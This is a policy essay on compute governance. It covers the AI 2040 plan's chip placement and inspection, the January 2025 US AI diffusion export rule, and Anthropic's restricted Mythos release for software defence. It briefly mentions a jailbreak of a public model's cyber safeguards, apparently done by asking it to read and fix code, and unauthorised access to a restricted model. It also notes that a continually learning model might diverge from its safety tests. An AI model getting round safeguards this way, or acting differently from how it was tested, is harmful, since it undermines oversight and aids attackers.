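To deal with the dry tinder, the plan puts new data centres where their owners cannot defend them. The United States would build its share of the chips added under the deal in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its share in Canada, next to the United States. If China broke the agreement and sent troops towards the American data centres, the United States could not hold the sites, but it could destroy its chips before leaving. China would do the same in Canada. Neither side would capture any chips or have to bomb the other's territory. AI 2040 calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

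AI 2040 chooses the data centres' locations based on what would probably happen in a crisis. If the data centres were far from the rival, the two armies might fight over them, one side might seize and keep its own, or both governments might decide that destroying them was not worth it. Any of these outcomes would leave somebody with a great many chips and no agreement.

Each side would also keep an agreed reserve of chips in storage, in proportion to the balance of power before the deal. Suppose the world had 200 million H100-equivalents and each side kept 10 million in reserve. If the deal collapsed and all the other chips were destroyed, 20 million would remain, and a large training run would take perhaps ten times as long. This would fix much of the problem with the MIRI draft, under which a state that hosts millions of chips keeps them after expelling the inspectors.

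But hidden chips would matter more after the destruction. A hidden stock of 500,000 is 0.25 per cent of 200 million chips but 2.5 per cent of 20 million. A government with such a stock would have somewhat less to fear from a collapse than its rival, so inspectors have one more reason to look for hidden chips early.

The arrangement also works only if destroying the chips would hurt both economies about equally. By the 2030s in the story, most businesses depend on AI. *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that if China depended on chips less than the United States did, it might want to trigger the destruction to gain an advantage. Chinese leaders might also fear that an erratic American president would trigger it over an unrelated quarrel. And nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show that missiles are in the air, whereas the sign that a rival is about to lose control of an AI might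 be a disagreement among experts.

### How likely the authors think failure is

One author puts the chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50 per cent. Another puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the monitored ones, or comes close enough to force a response, at around 20 per cent. These are personal judgements, and past agreements support them only loosely. Alexander mentions the American and Russian strategic arms treaties, which lasted for decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which by his count barely lasted two years.

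If the two risks were independent, the plan would have only a 40 per cent chance of avoiding both. They probably are not, because the discovery of a covert project could end the deal. The 20 per cent figure comes from a writer who thinks breakdown is the larger danger, even though he expects a successful covert project would lead to slightly worse results.

The same author gives a 95 per cent chance of a great future if governments carry out the plan well for ten years, 50 per cent if they slow AI for ten years with only crude limits on computing power, and 20 per cent if they do not slow it. The 95 per cent figure assumes most of what the plan's critics doubt, so it should not be treated as a forecast of what would happen if governments signed the deal. The estimates also explain why the authors want to use the time quickly, since a plan that needs fifty years is unlikely to be completed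 if the agreement has an even chance of failing within ten.

### Who would settle a disagreement

AI 2040 describes in detail how governments would see each other's research but says little about how they would decide what to allow. In one episode, a Chinese company in 2031 finds a promising way for models to keep learning while they work. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but US regulators think it is dangerous because a model that keeps learning may no longer behave as it did in its safety tests. The US president calls Xi Jinping, and after bargaining, threats and shouting, they agree to a ban. In general, AI 2040 expects governments to ban whatever most countries consider unsafe, with each country's view weighted by its bargaining power.

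*Is it Actually a Deal?* calls this half a deal. Agreements usually replace some bargaining with procedures, as the World Trade Organization does with its system for settling disputes. Two governments that could each wreck the other's economy would want to know what would have to happen before either did so, and without such rules they might refuse to sign. Adding these rules would be hard, the paper argues, because neither government would accept one that let the other win or gave third countries the deciding vote. The paper also finds no reason to expect wise decisions from a body in which the strongest prevail.

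Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to prescribe and still thought it had chosen well. He offered to adopt a better design if somebody proposed one. He argued that even without one, two governments are better placed if they can see each other's research and expect to lose their chips in a fight.

He may be right that this would improve on the present, but it does not answer the point about signing. A government that has not seen the danger from AI will be uncertain about it, but the danger from data centres beside a rival's border is obvious from the first day. The MIRI draft requires consensus in a council of two, which would also have left the 2031 dispute to the two leaders. However, it requires both inspectors' consent for a large training run, so a deadlock stops the run. The AI 2040 plan has no equally clear default for disagreements, but one could be added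 without changing where the chips are or who may inspect them.

### Surveillance of what people ask AI models

Monitoring chips can involve monitoring the people who use them. To check that an inference data centre is not secretly doing research, inspectors may need to see what its models are reading and writing. *Is it Actually a Deal?* describes a standard version of the plan in which governments could tap the cables and read almost any exchange with an AI, unencrypted. In a society that uses AI for business, engineering and election campaigns, this would cover nearly everything of importance. The ban on advanced open-weight models makes the problem worse, since nobody could avoid the taps by running a new frontier model at home.

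The plan does include some privacy. Operators could run certain models with zero data retention, meaning they would keep no record of what customers typed, but only models behind the frontier would qualify. The critic lists three worldwide limits: 100,000 H100-equivalents with full zero data retention for consumers, 100 million with a weaker, probabilistic version, and 100 billion with none. If the world reached all three limits, about one chip in a million would offer full privacy.

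The limit may be this low because verification has to become tighter as chips multiply. Inspectors have to assume that any chip without records might be part of a covert project. If governments will tolerate at most 100,000 unmonitored chips, that number cannot rise just because the world has more chips, so private use becomes an ever smaller share of the total. A complete halt would need less surveillance, because inspectors could rely mostly on declarations and visits to confirm that nobody was training large models. The loss of privacy therefore comes more from letting large-scale development continue under inspection than from regulating chips.

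Nothing in the plan would force governments to follow the privacy terms. The United States would have a reason to object and the means to retaliate if China hid chips, but if both governments began storing every conversation, each would gain information about its own citizens and neither would have a reason to complain. The public records would not necessarily expose the change, because they cover the research data centres. One commenter argued more generally that any plan that avoids concentrating power has a variant that differs only in giving more power to those who carry it out, and that they will prefer that variant.

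Kokotajlo answered that governments could do the same under every other proposed plan, and that most of those plans would make surveillance worse. Without a deal, he expects there to be fewer frontier companies in fewer countries, and the public to know less about how they train their models. He thought a complete halt was the only alternative that could plausibly be called less threatening. He asked the critic for a plan that would stop governments from becoming authoritarian, and said his own at least created better conditions for resisting them.

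This is a fair defence of the plan against an unregulated race, but the commenter's objection stands. Having more companies does not protect a customer if they all have to use monitored sites with the same taps. A stronger protection would be monitoring equipment that reports only whether a rule has been broken and physically cannot store conversations. Both governments would then have to replace hardware to start spying, and engineers could notice. Developers are working on such equipment, but it does not yet exist at the scale the plan would need.

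Kokotajlo also conceded that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban on open-weight models and with a much larger share of private use, and said he would still prefer it to the alternatives proposed so far. Negotiators could therefore drop both restrictions while keeping the control of chips.

The group's own method of estimating leaks gives a rough idea of how much publishing weights would help covert projects. If companies published the weights of every frontier model, a covert project would get all the progress that comes from larger training runs instead of a tenth of it. The leak would rise from 38 per cent to 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 100%, or about 84 per cent. Companies would probably publish only some of their models, and a rule could make them wait a year or two before doing so. The delay would keep covert projects further behind, but it would also hold back everyone who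 wanted to use AI in private.

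## Export limits on chips and model weights: the US rule of January 2025

The AI 2040 plan depends on two rival governments agreeing on where chips may go and who may hold model weights. In January 2025 the United States tried to settle both questions alone with an export rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. The rule required a US licence to send advanced AI chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any other country, but exempted some buyers and capped the purchases of others.

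No other government negotiated or signed the rule. It applied abroad because the US claims legal control over goods that foreign factories make with American technology, including nearly every advanced AI chip.

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, but exporters had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. Anyone judging the rule's effects therefore has to reason from its text and from what buyers did under other controls.

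### How many chips each country could buy

Companies based in eighteen allied countries and territories, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips without limit. They had to certify that they would not pass the chips on to outsiders or rent them to outsiders to train the largest models. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo remained almost completely cut off.

The countries in between faced quotas. There were about 120, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. They included India, Brazil and Singapore, as well as EU members such as Poland, because only ten of the European Union's 27 countries were on the allied list.

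The Bureau measured chips by total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. Each country's quota for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s. The table converts the main limits into H100-equivalents, which match the figures in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

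| Buyer in a capped country | Limit in H100-equivalents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| One company, without a licence | 1,700 | Each year |
| All ordinary licensed buyers together | 50,000 | 2025 to 2027 in total |
| The same buyers, if their government signs an agreement with Washington | 100,000 | 2025 to 2027 in total |
| One company that US officials have vetted | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | Early 2025 to 2027 |

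Small orders and chips bought by vetted companies did not count towards a country's quota of 50,000 chips, so a country could host many more than that. The quota limited only larger orders from buyers Washington had not vetted.

To pass the vetting, a company had to show that it did not depend on advanced chips made in China. It also had to report the chips at each of its facilities twice a year, according to the regulation's text in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), part of AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies. Applicants in capped countries had to explain how they could prove that their chips had not left the country, for example by timing messages between the chips and nearby secure servers. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if a chip's reply arrives within two milliseconds of the server sending a message, the chip cannot be more than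 about 200 kilometres away.

The Bureau meant the quota to let a country develop any model short of the frontier. But a country that put its whole quota of 50,000 H100s into one cluster, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, could have trained a model with 10^26 FLOP in about two months. That was the amount of training compute at which the Bureau began to control weights.

Even the small orders provided substantial computing power. At the same rate, 1,700 H100s could do the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3 in about 51 days. A week after the rule came out, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. *Silent Saboteurs*, a Rhodium Group analysis from early 2025, judged R1 comparable to OpenAI's o1. Rhodium Group also pointed out that developers with more chips could adopt DeepSeek's methods and build a better model. The quotas would have kept most countries behind the leaders,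 but they could not guarantee that a model trained within them would be harmless.

### Where an American company could put a million chips

A cloud company based in the United States or an allied country could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. In return, it had to limit the share of its computing power in each place. An American company could put no more than 50 per cent outside the United States, 25 per cent outside the United States and the allied countries, and 7 per cent in any one non-allied country.

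Suppose an American company owns one million identical chips. At least 500,000 have to stay in the United States. At most 250,000 can be outside the United States and the allied countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one country, such as Brazil. To use the full 250,000, the company would need data centres in at least four of these countries. It could then put another 250,000 chips in allied countries. If it had already put 500,000 chips in Germany and Japan, it could put none in Brazil.

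The regulation's limits are based on processing performance, so the number of chips allowed depends on how fast they are. If half of the company's million chips were H100s and the other half were twice as fast, it would own the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Its limit in Brazil would then be 105,000 H100s or 52,500 of the faster chips.

Because the limits were percentages, they favoured the largest companies. A cloud company with 100,000 chips could put only 7,000 in Kenya, while a competitor with a million could put 70,000 there.

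The limits also served different aims. The 7 per cent limit reduced what a company could lose if a government seized its data centres, a risk that the regulation required companies to plan for. The 50 per cent limit is harder to explain as a security measure, because the Bureau classed the allied countries as low-risk. The Bureau argued that theft was possible even in an ally with strong export controls, but chips are not obviously much safer in Texas than in Germany. The limit did more for American leadership, and the White House described the authorisation as a way of "keeping frontier training at home". French and Japanese companies had no duty to keep half their chips in their own countries.

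### The licence for weights, and the exemption for open models

The Bureau also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. According to the law firm Steptoe's analysis, *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, this would have been the first US export control on model weights. Officials would normally refuse licences for recipients based outside the allied countries. Companies from the United States and its allies that met security standards could store such weights abroad without a licence, except in embargoed countries.

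The control on weights was stricter than the control on chips because a thief can copy weights at no cost. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that a terrorist group that got the weights of an advanced model might keep the model's full capabilities permanently. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

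None of this applied to open-weight models. The Bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and it thought the benefits of publication outweighed the risks "for now". Small research groups could study the models' safety and work on defences against cyberattacks. Small companies could adapt them for purposes that large developers neglected, such as translation. Open-weight models were also the only advanced models that people in capped countries could run on their own chips without depending on a foreign company.

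The exemption left a large gap in the control on misuse. A developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to one bank in Brazil, but could have published the same weights for everyone, including criminals, without one. The Bureau also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open model, since nobody would have had much reason to steal them. If an open model had caught up with the best closed models, the control would therefore have applied to almost no models.

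As long as the best closed models were ahead of open ones, the licence and the security standards would have made the most dangerous weights harder to steal. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore goes too far in concluding that the rule's exemptions made the control largely symbolic. But the conflict between the rule's aims comes from what it regulates, because requiring a licence to publish weights would have kept open models from defenders as well as attackers.

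### What the authors said in the rule's defence

The Bureau had evidence that Chinese companies it wanted to exclude had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips in countries without restrictions. A rule that covered only China could not stop this, while a worldwide licence requirement would let officials see where chips went and who used them.

Timing also mattered because developers were planning clusters many times larger than any that existed, and officials expected some of them to be outside the United States. A government can refuse an export licence before a data centre is built, but it has little power over the chips once they are in another country. The Bureau wanted each generation of models to spread in stages, so that governments could understand the risks and prepare safety measures before the weights and the largest clusters were all over the world. It set the limits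 for vetted companies at about the size of the clusters the most advanced developers had used a year earlier.

Defenders of the rule could also say that it left most people's access alone. The White House claimed that the overwhelming majority of orders, including those from universities and hospitals, were below 1,700 chips. The rule put no new restrictions on using models over the internet, so a doctor in Nairobi could use the same model as one in New York. A company that needed more chips could apply for vetting.

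This is a strong reply to the objection that the rule would keep AI from most of the world. It is a weaker reply to worries about power, because a customer who uses a model over the internet depends on the company that runs it and on the government that regulates that company.

### Protection from theft at the price of dependence

The Bureau wanted to keep advanced AI away from hostile users, spread its economic and social benefits, and preserve American technological leadership. It did not aim to prevent concentration of power, and the White House wanted to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

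Suppose ordinary buyers in Brazil use their full quota of 50,000 chips, and one vetted Brazilian company owns 320,000 by 2027. Three American cloud companies, which own a million chips each, each put 70,000 in Brazil. The country would then host 580,000 chips, and 530,000 of them, or 91 per cent, would belong to companies that need Washington's continuing approval. According to the AGORA text, the United States could revoke the vetted companies' status if either government ended the agreement between them. Their chips would stay in Brazil, but the companies would have trouble replacing them as they aged.

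The United States wrote the terms alone and could change the quotas every year without asking anyone. The rule could have kept large clusters in secure buildings while leaving the capped countries less dependent on the United States. An international body could have set the security standards and vetted the operators, or the capped countries could have had a vote on the quotas.

Foreign governments had complained about American control of computing power before the rule existed. According to *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024), France's AI Commission said that Biden's 2023 executive order on AI would strengthen American dominance by slowing AI development elsewhere. That order mainly required companies to report large training runs and cloud companies to check who their customers were. Bernabei and colleagues expected countries with young AI industries,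 such as Saudi Arabia and Singapore, to resist joining an American-led system that held those industries back. Quotas imposed by Washington would probably not have made these governments more willing to accept a later treaty on chips.

When the diffusion rule came out, two members of the European Commission objected that it restricted some EU member states, and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Rhodium Group noted that the rule split the EU's internal market, and thought its fixed quotas and ratios might soon be out of date. Nvidia said the rule would weaken American competitiveness. Microsoft stood to benefit from the authorisation for large cloud companies, but still warned that countries subject to the caps would turn to China for AI technology.

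### Whether quotas would have sent buyers to China

If a company in Indonesia wants 60,000 chips and can get only 20,000 from American suppliers, it has a reason to buy the rest from Huawei. The United States would then lose the sale and its influence over how the company used those chips. The quotas could have weakened US leadership this way, though they were meant to protect it.

The export limits could also have made a later agreement harder to verify. American officials would have known how many chips each vetted facility had, but their records would not have included chips from Huawei. Suppose the world had 20 million H100-equivalents and buyers in capped countries got 400,000 of them from China. The chips missing from American records would be 2 per cent of the world's total, four times the share that an AI 2040 author thinks a covert project could divert. Most would be in ordinary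 commercial use, but inspectors would still have to find them. If China joined the agreement, its factories' sales records could fill much of the gap. Without China, inspectors would depend on reports from buyers who had chosen a supplier outside the American system, perhaps to avoid this kind of reporting.

The reporting duty and the quotas were separate terms, so the Bureau could have required reports without capping purchases. Buyers would then have had less reason to leave the American system.

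In early 2025 Chinese AI chips were a weak alternative to American ones. Huawei relied on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which had to make advanced chips with older lithography machines. According to press reports cited by Rhodium Group, 40 per cent of the AI processors SMIC made for Huawei were usable, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. Huawei also needed imported high-bandwidth memory, which the United States had restricted in December 2024. American officials could reasonably expect Chinese customers to take almost everything SMIC made, leaving little for export.

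Rhodium Group inferred that US policymakers wanted the rule to tie other countries to American infrastructure before China could make enough chips to compete. It argued that, by the time of the rule, they had already accepted that controls would push China to develop its own supply. A policy that openly aims to keep one country ahead also adds to the pressure to race, because it gives that country's rival a reason to hurry.

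The best evidence that buyers have changed suppliers comes from China, where Alibaba and reportedly DeepSeek have turned to Chinese chips. Restrictions on China may have encouraged both moves, but China's government has its own reasons to want a domestic chip industry. The scale of smuggling also suggests that many buyers there still want American chips.

These companies faced something close to a ban, so their choices are weak evidence of what buyers in Brazil or Poland, who could still get American chips in quantity, would have done. The quotas never bound those buyers, so nobody can know how many would have changed supplier. The threat was probably small in 2025 and would have grown as Chinese production increased, unless Chinese customers kept buying all of it.

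### The withdrawal, and US policy in late 2026

The Commerce Department said the rule's requirements would have stifled American innovation, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Steptoe reported that the department also argued the rule would have damaged diplomatic relations. Both complaints were mainly about the treatment of friendly countries, and the new administration continued the effort to keep advanced chips from China.

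On the day it announced the withdrawal, the Bureau published guidance on using advanced chips to train AI models and on preventing diversion, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). Another document explained how General Prohibition 10 applies to China's advanced chips. This part of US export law forbids people to deal in goods that they know are involved in a past or imminent breach of the export rules. Washington had dropped the quotas that might have driven buyers to Huawei, but it was still trying to discourage them from buying there. The warning about Chinese chips also gives their owners a reason to hide them from a future register.

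The Bureau planned to publish a formal notice of the withdrawal and a replacement rule, but gave no timetable or details for the replacement, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*.

In late 2026 US policy still restricts exports of advanced chips to China and, since November, Chinese companies' remote access to them. The diffusion rule had already barred vetted operators from renting out chips to train the largest closed models for companies based outside the United States and the allied countries, but it let them rent out chips to run existing models.

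The withdrawal also ended the plan to license exports of closed weights. The main American measures in dispute at the end of 2026 concern chips and access to them, so the security of closed weights depends largely on the companies that own them.

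## Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview and the defence of software

Without a licence rule for closed weights, the developer of a dangerous model was the first to decide who could use it. In April 2026, Anthropic had to make this decision for Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing programs to exploit them, which made it useful to both attackers and defenders. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. No agreement required this restriction, but it is a useful test of a rule that regulates release.

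### The first partners

On 7 April Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside partners, all American: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Most of the eleven partners make products that many others rely on, so one fix, or patch, can protect millions of users. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse.

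Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine. Developers had patched the flaws in these three examples before Anthropic described them.

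A small group from a private online forum gained access to the model without permission on the first day of the restriction, Lowenkron and Anderson (2026) reported for Bloomberg in *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access*.

### Finding flaws faster than people could fix them

Six weeks later, Anthropic reported in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic has an interest in impressive figures, but outside tests also suggest that Mythos Preview has strong cyber capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government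 body that tests models, found that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The table shows how far people had got with the serious flaws by 22 May.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by security researchers | 1,752 |
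| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Disclosed to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The rows overlap only in part, because some maintainers asked to see reports that nobody had checked yet. But the main constraint is clearly the human work that follows a scan. A model can scan code continuously, while a person has to reproduce each flaw, explain it to the maintainer and write a patch that does not break something else. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

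According to Anthropic, a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only the flaws already patched, about 14 per cent of those disclosed, and these may have been the easier ones. Anthropic gave reasons to expect faster progress. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, most of that time remained, and some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. Even so, the scans had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, judging by the share that researchers confirmed. Maintainers would need about six years to fix them all at a rate of 75 every six weeks, or about seven months at ten times that rate.

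Companies that were fixing their own code worked much faster. Customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. An organisation that Anthropic had refused access to Mythos Preview could therefore still fix many flaws, but it would miss the subtlest ones, which only an attacker with a stronger model would find.

### Who had to wait

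In late April Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access, which would have brought the total to about 120. The White House objected. Officials were worried about security, and some also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's own work, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic's Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. The second worry was about scarcity rather than misuse, since the government wanted its share of access to the model first.

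The government was not well placed to use that share. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) report in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that, as late as June, technology chiefs at US agencies said they had no clear direction from the White House on how to get or use Mythos.

The expansion went ahead on 2 June and was larger than the one the White House had opposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries had joined, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion* reported that they included NATO and the South Korean companies Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

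Restricted access is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it leaves out small institutions by design. A district hospital benefits when the maker of its patient-record system gets access. However, nobody with the model checks the hospital's own network, where a technician may have left an old server connected to the internet.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. OpenAI ran a similar scheme, vetting security researchers before giving them a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards. Access also gave companies that sell security products a commercial advantage, since they might find flaws that competitors without the model could not. Anthropic and OpenAI were therefore influencing which security companies would do well. They may have chosen fairly, but rejected applicants had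 nowhere to appeal.

At launch, the British institute was the only organisation outside the United States with access, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). The European Union was the most prominent applicant, and after weeks of talks Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access in late May. They still had to settle the conditions, including what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return. Analytics Insight listed ENISA as a participant in June, but the agency did not receive a model until September.

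### Why access stopped in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and its safeguards redirected questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, including some from people doing legitimate security work. Claude Mythos 5 was for Glasswing partners and lacked some of these safeguards. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*).

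The reasons remain uncertain because the department's letter is not public. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and said it had found only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Hoefer mentions a different explanation, that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. That account comes from a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with it.

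The order took Mythos 5 away from the defenders it was meant for. Some, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview, according to Constantin (2026) in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. Within two days, 54 security professionals had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the ban. They called it dangerous to "pull the best capabilities away from defenders" without good reason, as quoted by Poireault (2026) in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*.

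According to the letter, other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi 2.7, could already do the same work. This weakens both the case for the ban and the claim that the ban was dangerous, because attackers and defenders had the same alternatives. The letter's most convincing objection is to the abruptness of the shutdown, because a security team that has built its work around one model cannot replace it immediately.

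Two weeks later the department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, but the public version remained unavailable (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The partners were around 100 American organisations, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had used the time to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

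Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, as quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026).

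### What European governments and researchers concluded

The European Commission said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. In July, the Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. As Sevenard and Cook (2026) point out in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, the Commission concedes in the plan that companies develop the most capable models mainly outside the EU and that opaque processes often determine who can use them.

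European researchers agreed that the shutdown was a warning but disagreed on how to respond. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to build and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Mythos and should secure access by contract, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. The June order makes a contract look weak, since Anthropic had to obey it regardless of its promises to customers. A treaty between governments would offer more protection, as would Röttger's trade threats, which target the government that can issue such an order.

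ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, three months after its release to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). By then a newer version, Mythos 5.1, existed, but neither ENISA nor the British institute got it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Bloomberg attributes ENISA's delay partly to long negotiations over the type and scope of access and partly to the American restrictions, which left foreign institutions' access unclear even after Washington eased them.

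### Giving defenders the patch instead of the model

In August Anthropic began to offer customers the model's output without direct access to the model. Customers of Claude Security could have Mythos 5 scan their code and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes, which a person then had to review. Partners were building the model into other security products with the same limit on access, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). A user of such a product cannot ask the model to write an attack, because the product returns only a patch or an alert.

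A service that supplies only patches eases the conflict between preventing misuse and helping defenders more than any change to the list of partners could. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and people to need the most advanced defensive tools. It admitted about 200 organisations in the first eight weeks, and at that pace, admitting 200,000 would take more than 150 years. A company that only receives patches needs much less vetting, so the service can grow much faster.

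Some risk remains, because an attacker can learn where to look from a description of a flaw, and anyone can download open-source code and submit it as their own. Anthropic says the product is for code that the customer owns, and that it checks for abuse. An attacker would still have to write the exploit with another model or by hand.

In October Anthropic opened a larger programme with three levels of access. Security professionals can apply for the level that fits their work. Members of Project Glasswing moved into the Specialized Access level.

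### The adaptation buffer

Before Mythos existed, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, described this kind of delay as an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. During that time, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

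Toner was answering a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands indefinitely by tracking chips, securing weights and building safeguards into models. She accepts that the danger is real, but her objection rests on the difference between the frontier and a fixed level of capability. The best model costs more to train each year, so only a few developers can afford it and a government can watch them. But the cost of matching last year's best model falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

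A government trying to stop a terrorist from attacking a power grid would have to keep a fixed capability out of reach, so it would face the same problem as inspectors enforcing a fixed training limit. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch everyone who owned enough land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

She therefore supports delay as long as people use the time to prepare, and much of that preparation doesn't require AI. Developers can keep new models private for months or years and test them early to forecast which dangerous abilities are coming. Governments can meanwhile help the operators of power grids and hospitals rework their security, encourage companies to build new defensive tools with the best models, and plan how to recover from a large attack.

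Jamie Bernardi and colleagues had made a related case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), arguing that controls on developing and spreading AI become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and also block beneficial uses. They sorted society's other options by whether they take effect before the harmful use, between the use and the harm, or after the harm. For a cyberattack on a hospital, these might be prosecuting people who sell hacking tools, patching the hospital's software, and restoring patients' records from a tested backup. Project Glasswing concentrated on patching, though a hospital that was not admitted to it could still have improved its backups.

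Toner accepts that adaptation can fail. A new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, or security at critical sites might prove too hard to overhaul in time. She would be pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years. She also limits her argument to misuse. She is less hopeful that adaptation would help against loss of control, because people have long experience of criminals getting new tools but no experience of machines more capable than themselves.

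### How long the buffer lasts, and for whom

Whether an organisation benefits from a delay depends on when it gets access. Suppose attackers can download an open-weight model as capable as the restricted one after time L. If the organisation gets the restricted model after time a and needs time p to find and patch the flaws in its software, it is exposed for a + p − L. If this value is negative, the organisation finishes patching before attackers can download the open-weight model.

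Suppose open-weight models catch up after six months and patching takes three. A partner with access from the first day finishes patching three months before they catch up. An organisation admitted after four months finishes after seven, so it is exposed for one month. The next table adds a longer lag and an organisation that never gets access and cannot start patching until the open-weight model appears.

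| When the organisation gets a capable model | Open-weight lag of 6 months | Open-weight lag of 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 3 months to spare | 9 months to spare |
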